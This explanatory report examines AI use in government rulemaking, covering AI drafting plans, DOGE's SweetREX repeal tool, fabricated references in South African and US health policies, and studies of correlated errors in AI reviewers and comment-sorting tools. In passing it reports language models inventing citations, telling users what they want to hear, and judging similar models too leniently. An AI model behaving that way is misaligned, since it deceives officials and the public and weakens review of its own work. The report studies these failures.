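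The department's main reason for the plan is speed. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that getting a draft out of Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes, and that a rule should go from idea to complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, according to notes of the meeting.

Some staff were alarmed, saying that writing a rule takes knowledge of the subject, the statutes and the case law, and that a mistake could lead to lawsuits, injuries or deaths. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high-school intern write the rules. The presenter expected staff to catch any text that Gemini invented, but by the time of ProPublica's report, the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since President Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers.

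The plan may be less advanced than Zerzan suggested when he called the department the "point of the spear". A senior technology official in the administration told ProPublica that such talk was "very much a marketing thing". But the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, according to an employee briefed on it. That rule was still unpublished, so outsiders could not check it.

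### A tool for repealing rules

TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law* summarises a July 2025 Washington Post report on a plan by DOGE, the cost-cutting team, to use an AI tool to examine around 200,000 federal regulations and mark about half of them for deletion. DOGE wanted those regulations gone by January 2026. The tool had already been used to make decisions on 1,083 sections of housing regulation in under two weeks. A housing department employee said that the tool had made several errors, and that its output described the drafters of some regulations as having misunderstood the law.

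Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, later obtained records of how the housing department was supposed to use the tool, which DOGE called SweetREX. According to FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, the tool would recommend keeping, deleting or partly deleting each rule. Lawyers would review the recommendations, and staff would make the final decision. But the instructions made elimination "the default case", and anyone who disagreed had to enter their reasons in a spreadsheet. An official who spotted a mistaken deletion could therefore stop it only by writing an explanation, which accepting it did not require.

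A person familiar with the records told FedScoop that nobody could tell from the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules, whether the housing department had repealed anything based on SweetREX's output. James Goodwin and Arvind Salem write in Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA* that DOGE reportedly used the tool to write all the deregulatory rules at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

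The administration's regulatory plan for 2026 targets 702 rules, according to *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations* (Revell, 2026). That is far fewer than DOGE's 100,000, possibly because DOGE was counting individual sections, many of which can be repealed by one new rule. There is no public record of how many of the 702 rules AI chose or will help to rewrite. In August 2026, SEJ quoted a Bloomberg report on AI in rulemaking, and the examples it gave were of agencies sorting comments, not drafting rules.

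### South Africa withdraws its AI policy

The errors in one South African draft policy are much better documented. On 10 April 2026 the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published a draft national policy on AI and gave the public until 10 June to comment. The draft proposed several new institutions, including an AI ethics board and a fund to compensate people harmed by AI. The department had started work on it in 2024, and the Cabinet had approved it for publication.

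By 25 April the news outlet News24 had reported that some of the draft's references were fictitious. Its journalists checked all 67 references for *Govt’s draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026). They could not find the "AI Policy Journal" that the draft cited. When references named real journals, they asked the editors. The managing editor of the *South African Journal of Philosophy* replied that the journal had not published the cited article, or anything by anyone with the first author's surname. Johan Fourie, an economic historian at Stellenbosch University, looked for three of the references and concluded that they didn't exist. He then asked an AI tool, which could not find them either. News24 was sure that at least six references were invented but could not establish the full number.

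The department at first called these "minor referencing discrepancies" that did not affect the substance of the policy. On 26 April the minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft. SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) reported him as saying that the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and that someone had most plausibly included AI-generated citations without checking them. Formal notice of the withdrawal appeared on 12 June (ITWeb, *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted*, 2026), two days after the original deadline for comments. Whitehead (2026) took the headline of an article, *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*, from Malatsi's explanation in September.

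Publication exposed an error that the department and the Cabinet had both missed. Journalists found it after about two weeks, but they were working outside the formal consultation, and the error was the easiest kind to check. They needed no knowledge of AI policy to write to an editor and ask whether an article existed.

The consultation ended before commenters could do much about harder problems. The law firm DLA Piper raised several in *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), asking who would pay for the compensation fund, who would count as an "AI professional" and how anyone would measure compliance. These are gaps more than demonstrable errors, but a commenter who tried to estimate the fund's cost might well have found an error.

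People also disagree about how much the false references revealed about the rest of the draft. *Credibility, Legitimacy and South Africa’s AI Policy Moment*, an essay on Substack, argues that the policy was in many respects strong and followed a long process involving academics and civil society. Fourie thought that doubts about the references would understandably spread to the whole document. Both views are reasonable. Nobody has shown that AI wrote the body of the policy, but a sentence citing an invented reference was not based on a real study.

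The public will not see a new version until the Cabinet approves it for comment, which officials do not expect before March 2027 (Whitehead, 2026, *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*). At least six bad references will have delayed public scrutiny of the rest of the policy by 11 months or more.

### Fake studies in American health policy

In May 2025 a US government commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on children's health. It cited studies that did not seem to exist and misinterpreted others, according to Techdirt's *RFK Jr.’s MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Seem To Exist* (2025). Journalists again noticed the problems. Reporters at the news site NOTUS checked the references and contacted some of the supposed authors, including an epidemiologist who said she had not written the paper listed under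 her name.

In a second case, a federal judge found that the health department had based its teen pregnancy policy on citations that do not exist, according to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026). Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) says the department had also misread real studies. The fake citations were in documents inviting organisations to apply for grants. Grants are exempt from notice-and-comment, so the department did not have to ask the public about the policy first.

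Crosscheck adds that the false citations appeared exactly where the law required evidence and the department had none. A language model is likely to invent something in such places. An official who cannot find a supporting study may give up or change the policy, whereas a model asked for one may produce a fake reference that looks real.

All these cases involve invented references because a reference to a nonexistent study is one of the few errors that people readily recognise as the work of AI. If a model wrote a wrong assumption about fuel prices into a cost estimate, readers might not notice it, and those who did would probably take it for an economist's mistake. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to which errors are most common in AI-written drafts.

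Medical journals have a similar problem. Price (2026), in *One in 277 PubMed Indexed Papers in 2026 Shows Fabricated References*, quotes a researcher, Hosseini, who calls invented references "low-hanging fruit". Hosseini thinks inaccurate, biased or incomplete AI-generated citations are a bigger problem, and says researchers are far from being able even to detect them.

### Which errors AI makes more likely

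In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, describes three features of language models that offer a way to think about the errors nobody has caught. The models produce plausible text that may or may not be accurate. They are good on subjects that people have written about a lot, but can do badly on specific facts unless someone supplies the documents. They also tend to do what users ask and give them the answers they want to hear. Ascher calls this a layperson's analysis and expects parts of it to become outdated quickly.

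AI drafting should make simple slips rarer, such as the grammatical mistake in the boiler rule. But it makes invented citations more likely, because people seldom make up a whole article by accident. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes a test in which researchers gave eight generations of free ChatGPT models about 100 legal drafting tasks and checked more than 8,000 citations. GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented 6.57 per cent of its citations. At that rate, a list of 67 references would contain about four false ones. OpenAI has released newer models, and an agency can look up every reference before it publishes. But the researchers also found that the newer models in the test cited more cases, and more obscure ones, which makes checking slower.

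Whether an AI draft contains mistakes of law depends largely on what the official asks for. Models can explain a well-known statute clearly, but Ascher warns that they will also build weak but presentable arguments if the user wants them. Ascher found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, generally refused to make objectively wrong legal arguments when instructed to be candid. The SweetREX instructions, by contrast, treated repeal as the starting point. A model given such instructions could easily conclude, wrongly, that a regulation exceeds an agency's authority. Outside lawyers could catch that error if the agency publishes its legal reasoning.

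Ascher worries about mistakes of fact and modelling because good prose can hide them. Readers may accept a confident, well-written draft without checking it, a tendency known as automation bias. Models can also repeat errors in their training material. If a department's earlier rules assign boilers to buildings at random, a model that drafts the next rule will probably do the same, and its draft may justify the choice more fluently than the department did. Commenters would then have to find the same flawed assumption in a draft with fewer awkward sentences to make them suspicious.

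AI drafting probably makes little direct difference to errors that only the affected people can see. A model has no access to what a hospital pays for gas unless the figure is written down somewhere it can find, and the Energy Department's officials did not know the figure either. The timetable could make things worse, though, because agencies learn about some of these errors from early talks with industry, and 30 days is probably too short for many such talks.

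Errors can also come from outside the agency. Agencies are receiving AI-generated reports with fabricated citations, wrong references to regulations and generic text that isn't about the site in question, according to slides from a National Association of Environmental Professionals (NAEP) conference. An official who relies on such a report can put its errors into a proposal without using AI.

### Errors a model could remove

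Human officials made all the mistakes described so far in the boiler rule, and a language model might have caught several of them before publication. A model asked to compare the final rule with the proposal would have had a good chance of detecting that the two contradicted each other on the legal standard of evidence. It might also have flagged the implausible burning hours.

Ascher recommends that agencies use a model to produce arguments against their proposal, look for its weaknesses and summarise the research on each side. Because a model may give different answers to the same question, staff can ask it more than once and treat conflicting answers as a warning. Ascher also points out that senior officials have always had to rely on subordinates who make mistakes, so agencies have some experience of managing this risk.

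Faster drafting could also help an agency correct errors. With a tool that helped staff work through the objections and redraft quickly, the Energy Department might have had more time to investigate the disputed boiler figures before the court's 90-day deadline. However, the tool could not have supplied data the department lacked.

Nobody seems to have compared error counts in AI-written and human-written proposals, so AI drafting may already remove more errors than it adds. Whether it does probably depends on how well staff check the drafts. Ascher's test is whether checking takes less effort than doing the work from scratch. A lawyer can easily check a model's claim that a rule is consistent with one court decision, but checking that it is consistent with every relevant decision could take as long as doing the research without AI. Ascher is therefore extremely sceptical of plans like the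 Transportation Department's to automate most of the work.

### More proposals for the same readers

More errors could survive consultation if agencies used AI to publish many more drafts, even if it made each draft more accurate. Zerzan told colleagues at the Transportation Department, "We're flooding the zone." The charities, trade associations and engineers who check agencies' drafts would not automatically have more time to do so.

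Suppose a small consumer group has time to study ten proposals a year and finds half of the errors in each. No other outsider checks the proposals, and the agency corrects every error the group reports. Now suppose AI lets the agency publish four times as many proposals, each with half as many errors.

| | Before AI drafting | With AI drafting |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals a year | 10 | 40 |
| Errors in each proposal | 4 | 2 |
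| Errors in all proposals | 40 | 80 |
| Errors the group finds | 20 | 10 |
| Errors that remain | 20 | 70 |

The group finds fewer errors because it reads as many proposals as before, and each contains fewer. The total number of errors left more than triples. The average per rule falls only slightly, from 2 to 1.75, because the agency's better drafting mostly replaces the checking the group used to do.

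Real outsiders would do better than this if they concentrated on the proposals that matter most. A large industry can also hire more readers than a small charity usually can, so the errors that survive would tend to be those the industry has no reason to report. Spangher and colleagues found that many provisions already draw only one or two comments, so if one busy expert skips a proposal, some of its provisions may lose half their readers.

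Agencies may not be able to publish four times as many proposals, because White House officials still have to review the important ones, and someone has to read the comments and defend the final rule in court. Ascher thinks agencies should generate only as much text as their staff can properly check. The Transportation Department's targets for drafting time include no such limit. Outsiders can try to keep up by using AI to read the drafts, which will help most if their models detect things the agency's model missed.

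## Do AI-written comments catch what AI-written drafts get wrong?

A charity that cannot read forty proposals a year can ask a chatbot to read them, but this only helps if the chatbot finds errors. The evidence on whether it would is indirect. The largest study of AI-written comments measured how closely they resemble human ones. The most direct test of whether AI can find errors used computer code, tutorials and presentation scripts instead of rules. Other researchers have measured how often different models make the same mistakes, which matters if the agency and its critics both use AI.

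### What five models wrote about 558 rules

Spangher and colleagues built a test called DOCKETBench from their collection of federal comments. They chose 558 rulemakings, each with between 5 and 100 proposed provisions and at least three human claims about them. These rulemakings contained 22,837 provisions and 43,371 distinct human claims.

The researchers gave the provisions of each rule to five models (OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5, and two versions of Meta's Llama 3) and asked them to predict what comments the public would submit, writing each as a specific claim about a numbered provision. For every AI claim, a program picked the three human claims closest in meaning, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each pair made the same point. In a blind check of 52 pairs, human labels matched the model's 87 per cent of the time.

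In the main runs, 18 to 30 per cent of the AI claims matched something a human had said about the same rule, and the models reproduced 27 to 40 per cent of the human claims.

The researchers then had each model write as seven kinds of stakeholder, including a company, a labour union and a law firm, and pooled the results. GPT-5 now covered 60 per cent of the human claims, up from 38 per cent, but mostly because it wrote about three times as many claims. The share that matched a human claim rose only from 18 to 20 per cent. When the models wrote as a particular group, their claims were hardly more likely to match that group's real claims than to match those of other groups.

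The AI claims also differed from the human ones in what they argued. The researchers sorted GPT-5-mini's claims by the change they wanted and the kind of argument they made:

| Share of claims that | GPT-5-mini | Human commenters |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a provision to be modified | 86% | 44% |
| Oppose a provision | 5% | 30% |
| Make a procedural argument, such as that the wording is unclear | 60% | 16% |
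| Make a technical argument | 17% | 22% |
| Argue from values | 5% | 27% |
| Draw on experience | 0.8% | 5.8% |

People concentrate on the few provisions that affect them, and they commented on 46 per cent of the provisions in an average rule. The models made claims about 78 to 99 per cent. GPT-5-mini typically made about 46 claims per rule, whether people had made 3 claims about the rule or 12,857.

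Facts helped GPT-5 more than role-playing did. When the researchers gave it statutes, studies and figures that people had cited in comments on other rules, the share of its claims that matched a human claim rose from 18 to 25 per cent. It also became more selective, reproducing 29 per cent of the human claims, down from 38. The same material raised GPT-5-mini's share of matching claims by less than two percentage points.

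Asking the model for evidence without supplying any worked badly. When a prompt in a side experiment told it to cite the law, 86 per cent of its claims cited a statute, compared with 16 per cent of human claims. Spangher and colleagues think the model's citations were probably invented. If a docket were full of them, officials would have new errors to check.

### What the unmatched claims might be

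DOCKETBench measures how closely AI comments resemble human ones, and does not assume that the human comments are correct. An AI claim without a human match could be worthless, or it could report an error that every human commenter missed. Between 55 and 63 per cent of the AI claims made a new point about a subject that human commenters had raised.

Most of these points are probably worth little, because it is easy to complain that almost any provision is unclear. But GPT-5-mini alone made about 16,000 of them, so if one in a hundred identified a real mistake, that would be about 160 errors that no commenter reported. Checking a random sample by hand would give a first estimate of that share. Many human claims would also fail the matching test, since the median provision that receives any comments receives only two.

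The test also gave the models little chance to find errors. Their instruction was to write the comments people were likely to send, so a model that followed it well would not mention a mistake that only a specialist would notice. The prompt included the provisions of each rule but not the reasoning in the preamble, so in the boiler case it would have omitted the assumption about heat, the random assignment and the odd burning hours.

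The newest models in the test came out in August 2025, and the researchers ran them at low reasoning effort, which limits how long a model works on a problem before answering. A model from late 2026, given the whole docket and told to look for mistakes, could do far better. Improving the model is less likely to fix its lack of firsthand experience, such as paying a gas bill.

### Five hundred comments from one model

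If an error is hard to notice, more readers should help. When each of *n* readers has the same chance *p* of noticing it, and the readers are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of them does is:

P(found) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 500 readers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of catching an error, the chance that at least one of them catches it is 99.3 per cent. The argument that one good comment is enough depends on this high combined chance, since it doesn't matter which reader catches the error.

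When one model writes 500 comments on a draft, they can all miss the same error, so they don't amount to 500 independent checks. If the model also wrote the draft, it has a fair chance of catching errors that it made by accident and would not repeat on a second attempt. But it gets some things wrong nearly every time, perhaps because a misreading of a statute is common in its training data. The drafter and reviewer then share a blind spot, and the model will accept the error in review for the same reason it wrote it.

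Suppose, for illustration, that one model wrote the draft and all the AI comments, and that it cannot detect 40 per cent of its own errors but finds all the others. Suppose also that each human reader has a 1 per cent chance of noticing any given error.

| Who reads the draft | Share of errors found |
|---|---|
| 500 independent readers | 99.3% |
| The drafting model, however many comments it writes | 60% |
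| The drafting model and 20 human readers | 67% |
| The drafting model and 200 human readers | 95% |
| 200 human readers without AI | 87% |

The 200 people find 87 per cent of the errors that the model cannot detect, which raises the share of all errors found from 60 to about 95 per cent. Using both finds the most errors, but a docket with thousands of AI comments and 20 human readers does worse than one with 200 human readers and no AI. If AI comments discouraged people from reading drafts themselves, consultation could find fewer errors even as the number of comments rose.

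The 40 per cent figure is invented, and the true one might be much lower. The same model may catch more errors when a commenter tells it to attack a draft than it did when an official told it to justify one, and real commenters use models from several companies. People are not fully independent either, because engineers in one industry often share assumptions.

### Would another company's model notice?

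If two models each miss 40 per cent of the errors in a draft, the share that both miss depends on how closely their failures coincide:

missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of errors that each model misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If each model misses 40 per cent and their misses are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), together they miss 16 per cent. If they always miss the same errors (ρ = 1), together they still miss 40 per cent, and the second model adds nothing.

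In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), leading models judged which of two chatbot answers was better on a standard test. The errors of judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as between different versions of Google's Gemini. If the same correlation held for errors in draft rules, two models from different companies would both miss about 26 per cent of them, so using another company's model to write comments would help but still leave many errors undetected.

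Many other studies have found that different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random guessing. Models from the same company made the same mistakes more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

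Greater accuracy can still reduce the share of errors that both models miss. If two better models each missed 20 per cent of errors, only about 14 per cent would be missed by both, even if the correlation between their misses rose to 0.6.

A model from a different family may also be worse at spotting errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses the formula above to study how often two models accept the same false statement. It covers 15 models whose developers publish the internal parameters, so each verdict could be read from the model's internal activity instead of its written answer. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted changed little, falling from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent with one method of reading the activity and rising from 8.4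 to 8.9 per cent with another. Across individual pairs, the share ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent. A commenter choosing a second model should therefore check its accuracy before considering who made it.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports a correlation of only 0.07 between the mistakes of a leading model and those of a freely downloadable one. But suppose the leading model misses 40 per cent of the errors in a draft and the downloadable model misses 60 per cent. About 26 per cent of the errors then get past both, the same as with two leading models, because the downloadable model's higher miss rate offsets the benefit of the lower correlation.

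When many models read a draft, the errors that matter most are those they all miss. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often models fail together. All 67 models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed on the same 5.2 per cent of a set of mathematics problems. Smaller groups of models failed together on 7.9 per cent of programming tasks and 12.7 per cent of open-ended science questions.

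These shares are far below the 40 per cent in the illustration, but they describe exam-style questions with known answers. The mathematics figure also rests on only 17 problems, and a few of those may have had wrong answer keys. Chen found less joint failure on the science questions when they were multiple-choice, which lets a model pick the right answer without being able to work it out, but commenters on a rule don't get a list of possible errors to choose from.

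### Similar models are lenient with each other

A commenter may ask a model whether the agency's analysis is sound. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested something similar in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, by having nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, a Llama model scored 51 per cent on a multiple-choice version of the test and a small model in Alibaba's Qwen series scored 41 per cent, but a large Qwen model marked the small Qwen model 71 per cent correct and the Llama model 67 per cent.

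Kim and colleagues describe how a model marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer itself. In their data, models used as judges tended to overrate less accurate models, especially those from the same company. An agency's draft could therefore get a better review than it deserves from a model like the one that wrote it, and the commenter would have no sign that anything was wrong.

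Agreement among several models is weak reassurance too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

independent votes = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

With the same correlation, even a thousand models would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. Kohli estimated that ten people were equivalent to between four and six, so people's errors are also correlated, but less so. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9 per cent of the time. "Wrong" means that they differed from the majority of 100 people, and some of the sentences were ambiguous.

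Commenters do not need a majority to find an error, though. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a legal question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84 per cent of the questions and the best single model on 91 per cent, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98 per cent. Some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses, since the questions were multiple-choice. Still, a docket with comments from many different models could contain the right answer even when most of the comments are wrong, and an agency that followed the majority would reject it.

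### 150 planted errors

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) comes closest to testing how well AI finds errors. The experiment used 30 documents written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6: ten pieces of computer code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, such as false facts, contradictions and missing steps. Song then had the same model review the documents in a fresh session and compared its reviews with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models.

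Two reviews by the model that wrote the documents found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model together found 56.7 per cent. Of the errors that either kind of reviewer found, both kinds found 41 per cent.

This fits the idea of a shared blind spot, but GPT-5.4 may also have been the better reviewer, since a pair of its reviews did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. The weakest outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no higher than the model that wrote the documents. The study is small, and its records of the same-model reviews contain no raw output. Song excluded one of those runs because 92 per cent of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the files, so they may not have been the model's own words.

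The errors in the experiment were also planted. Claude had no particular reason to overlook mistakes it had not made, so the experiment probably understates how much a model misses when it reviews its own work. On the other hand, the reviewers had only the document and in some cases the original request, whereas an agency's docket contains data and studies that a model could check a draft against.

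Even the mixed pair missed 43 per cent of the errors, and further reviews may not find the rest. Song reports that in an earlier experiment with a single model, a second round of review produced 62 per cent more false alarms without finding more real errors. Commenters can raise false alarms with little effort, but officials have to spend time checking them.

### What a model can check and what someone has to tell it

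AI commenters should do best on slips and false citations. A model with access to a library catalogue can look up every reference in a draft. Even if the same model invented a reference, the catalogue should show that it doesn't exist. The journalists who exposed South Africa's draft policy checked 67 references, which would be far less work for a model. Misleading citations of real studies are harder to catch. To notice that the Energy Department's climate report had left out the findings on protein and vitamins, a model would have to read the original research and recognise that the omission mattered.

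Catching mistakes of law depends more on how people use the model. The Colombian results suggest that a commenter who asks five chatbots whether a rule exceeds an agency's powers may get the same wrong answer from all five. Giving a chatbot the statute and the main cases should help more than asking another chatbot the same question.

Some factual and modelling mistakes are also visible in what the agency publishes. An AI model can make thousands of comparisons like the one that exposed the implausible burning hours in the boiler case. When an agency releases its data and calculations, a commenter can also have a model rerun them with a different assumption. Arithmetic determines the result, so a blind spot shared by the drafting and commenting models cannot hide it.

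But someone has to question the assumption of random assignment first. A model that would copy it from earlier rules when drafting may also accept it when reviewing. A person who sells boilers is more likely to object, because they have watched customers compare fuel bills.

Forecasts have a similar weakness. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the predictions of three older models from different companies on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters, the correlation is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. If an agency's model predicts fuel prices that are too high, the commenters' models may well do the same, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

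The calculation with 200 human readers is also too optimistic for facts that only the affected people know, because it gave every reader a 1 per cent chance of noticing each error. Nearly everyone has no chance of noticing a wrong price for a hospital's gas contract, but the hospital's manager could spot it at once if she saw the department's figure. Adding 10,000 readers would make no difference unless they included her or someone in her position.

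Tools like the ones Caputo proposes could help reach her. A chatbot might then write every word of her comment, but she would have to supply the price that exposes the error, because without her the chatbot could only leave it out or make one up.

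## Can agencies find the comments that matter and act on them?

A comment that reports an error is useful only if someone at the agency notices it. Suppose an agency receives 20,000 comments on a draft rule, and three of them, all from hospital managers, explain why its estimate of gas prices is wrong. If staff read 1,000 comments chosen at random, they have a 5 per cent chance of reading any particular one. The chance that they read at least one of the three is:

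P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − 0.05)³ ≈ 14%

For a 90 per cent chance, they would have to read about 10,700 comments, more than half of the docket.

A sorting tool that picks out 90 per cent of such comments does far better. If its misses are independent, it will miss all three only once in a thousand times (0.1³). But a tool can reach 90 per cent by catching every ordinary comment and missing every comment of some unusual type, such as a scanned letter with a table of prices. If the three managers all sent letters like that, the tool would miss all of them. An overall accuracy figure is therefore a poor guide to how well a tool finds rare comments, unless the testers also checked which ones it missed.

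### Where a point can drop out

Agencies sorted comments long before they had language models. Contractors photocopied the comments, cut them up and put the pieces into categories, as Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, recalled in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026). AI tools do similar work in up to five steps. Suppose a hospital manager submits an eight-page PDF that gives the price in her gas contract on page six.

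1. The software converts the file to text and extracts the passages that make a point, leaving out addresses and greetings. If it skips page six, no later step can recover the price.
2. It groups similar comments so that staff can read one from each group. If most of her letter follows a hospital association's template, the software may treat it as another copy.
3. A model labels each comment with a topic and a position. "Opposes, cost to hospitals" would be an accurate label for her letter, but it hides the fact that she has found a wrong number.
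4. A model summarises the comments on each topic. Her point appears in one letter, and it competes for space with complaints that appear in hundreds.
5. A model drafts the agency's replies. If it works from the summary and the summary omits the price, the reply will omit it too.

If each of the five steps kept a rare point 90 per cent of the time, the point would survive all of them only 59 per cent of the time. Staff can avoid most of this loss by going back to the original letters, but the more of them they read, the less time the software saves.

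### Extracting the passages

The most detailed public tests of the first step come from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), which builds AI tools for environmental reviews. Agencies take public comments on these reviews much as they do on rules. In *Testing Artificial Intelligence Tools to Streamline the Public Comment-Review Process*, Parker, Miracle and colleagues (2024) had several models divide letters into separate comments and sort them by subject. On one short letter, the models' results closely matched people's. On a similar-looking letter, every model failed, returning contact details and email headers instead of the writer's arguments. Parker and colleagues warn that when AI fails to recognise part of a letter, the agency may never discover a relevant comment.

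They also trained a model to separate sentences that belonged to a comment from sentences that didn't. In one test it correctly identified 91 per cent of the comment sentences, about as many as the imaginary sorting tool, but only 17 per cent of the other sentences. It labelled nearly everything a comment, so staff using it would have had almost as much to read as before.

The laboratory's next tool had the opposite problem. It divides the work into small tasks, has a model criticise its own output, and keeps a record that staff can inspect. PNNL's *CommentNEPA* (2025), a set of conference slides, compares the tool's selections with those of experts on 250 letters about solar power on public land and the protection of migratory birds. The experts had also selected about 78 per cent of what the tool selected, but the tool found only about 20 per cent of what the experts had selected. It did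 worse on longer documents, where companies and campaign groups tend to put their technical arguments.

The tool may have lost fewer than 80 per cent of the points, because experts tended to mark more text than the model did, and a short quotation can carry the same point as a whole paragraph. The developers also ran the test without the expert feedback that the tool is meant to learn from. In one example, the experts had filed a letter under headings such as "Disturbed Lands", but an official would learn more from the model's note, which recorded the writer's wish for solar panels on contaminated sites to spare undisturbed land.

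The Department of Energy says the wider set of tools makes experts up to 50 per cent more efficient. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many points the tools missed that the experts would have caught.

### Four models label the same comments

In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested the labelling step on 1,260 comments about a US Department of Agriculture rule on which foods a shop must stock if it accepts food stamps. They asked four models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium) to identify each commenter's position and to give their main argument in one or two words. They repeated this with five versions of the instructions.

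On 150 comments that people had also labelled, the models correctly told supporters from opponents 93 to 96 per cent of the time on average. But they rarely agreed about the argument. Even after the researchers grouped labels with similar meanings, all four models assigned the same theme to only 1.4 per cent of the comments, and between them they produced three or four different themes for 78 per cent.

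The researchers then gave the models 17 categories that nutrition researchers had developed for the same docket. All four now agreed on 29.9 per cent of the comments. Their choices matched the human labels between 41 per cent (Mistral) and 70 per cent (Gemini) of the time.

Some of this disagreement is harmless, because a comment can make several points and the models had to choose one. But the choice affects what an official sees. A convenience-store worker wrote that a requirement to keep a fixed number of items on display would make perishable food spoil. Gemini labelled the comment "inventory waste", which would alert an official to a practical flaw in the rule. Llama and Mistral both labelled it "small business impact", which could describe hundreds of other comments.

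In a smaller test, a human reader labelled 40 comments, then revised the labels after seeing the models' versions. The reader changed 21 labels, and 9 of the new ones expressed an idea that none of the models had come up with at first. This was one person's reading of one docket, and Najera and colleagues did not ask whether any comment reported an error. Their results still show that a model can score above 90 per cent on the usual test and give an official a very different picture of the docket than another model would.

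### What summaries leave out

Language models' summaries of public debates tend to under-represent minority views. In *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI mediated public consultation*, Mahajan checked how well official summaries reflected submissions to Canada's 2025 consultation on its AI strategy. The study covered two topics and 5,253 records from 2,861 participants. On average, the summaries were closer to the submissions than random text of the same length, but whether the difference was statistically significant depended on the software used for the comparison. The poorly covered submissions were concentrated especially in criticism of educational technology and distrust of technology and its oversight.

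A systematic miss like this makes an average misleading. It is weaker evidence about errors, because a person can distrust technology without having found a mistake in a policy.

The British government's tool, Consult, identifies themes in consultation responses and sorts the responses into them. In 2025 officials tested it on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, such as lip fillers, that had received more than 2,000 responses. The government reported that the tool's results were nearly identical to those of officials and that the remaining differences hardly affected the ranking of themes. This is reassuring if the aim is to identify the most common concerns. But a theme with three responses would rank near the bottom whether or not the tool had found them all, so the test is little evidence that it would find responses like those from the hospital managers.

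A model that goes on to recommend changes may also give too much weight to how many commenters take a position. *AI Generated Regulation Not Ready for Prime Time Yet*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares a model's draft of a final rule with the one the Transportation Department issued. The model's recommendations seemed to depend too much on the number of commenters and too little on their evidence, though it did better at summarising comments. Newer models may have improved on this, but a model with this flaw would tend to ignore a single good comment that the agency must answer by law.

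### What agencies have tried

*Analyzing Public Comments on Proposed Rule*, a short description published by the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), covers a pilot that used a model to analyse comments about Head Start, the federal preschool programme for low-income families. The model tagged passages by topic, sentiment and purpose (for example, asking a question or making a suggestion) and drafted a summary for each topic. Programme experts then reviewed the comments by topic and refined the summaries. HHS retired the tool in February 2024.

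The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of the same department, developed a tool that only groups similar comments. Staff then read every comment, according to HHS's *Use of Natural Language Processing for Topic Modeling to Automate Review*. That should protect rare points reasonably well, because a comment in the wrong group still reaches a human reader.

In July 2023 the CDC also began work on a tool that estimates whether each commenter supports a proposal. It started with a proposed change to foreign quarantine rules, according to HHS's *Using Generative AI for Stance Analysis of Public Comments*. According to the Bloomberg report that SEJ quoted in August 2026, the CDC now uses generative AI for this purpose, and the Transportation Department uses AI agents to categorise comments and detect their sentiment.

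The department published no accuracy figures with these descriptions. Even a perfect measure of support would do little to find errors, because a doctor who strongly supports a safety limit may be the one who notices a misplaced decimal point in it. Sorting by sentiment would group her comment with thousands that only express thanks.

### Has an agency considered a comment that only a model has read?

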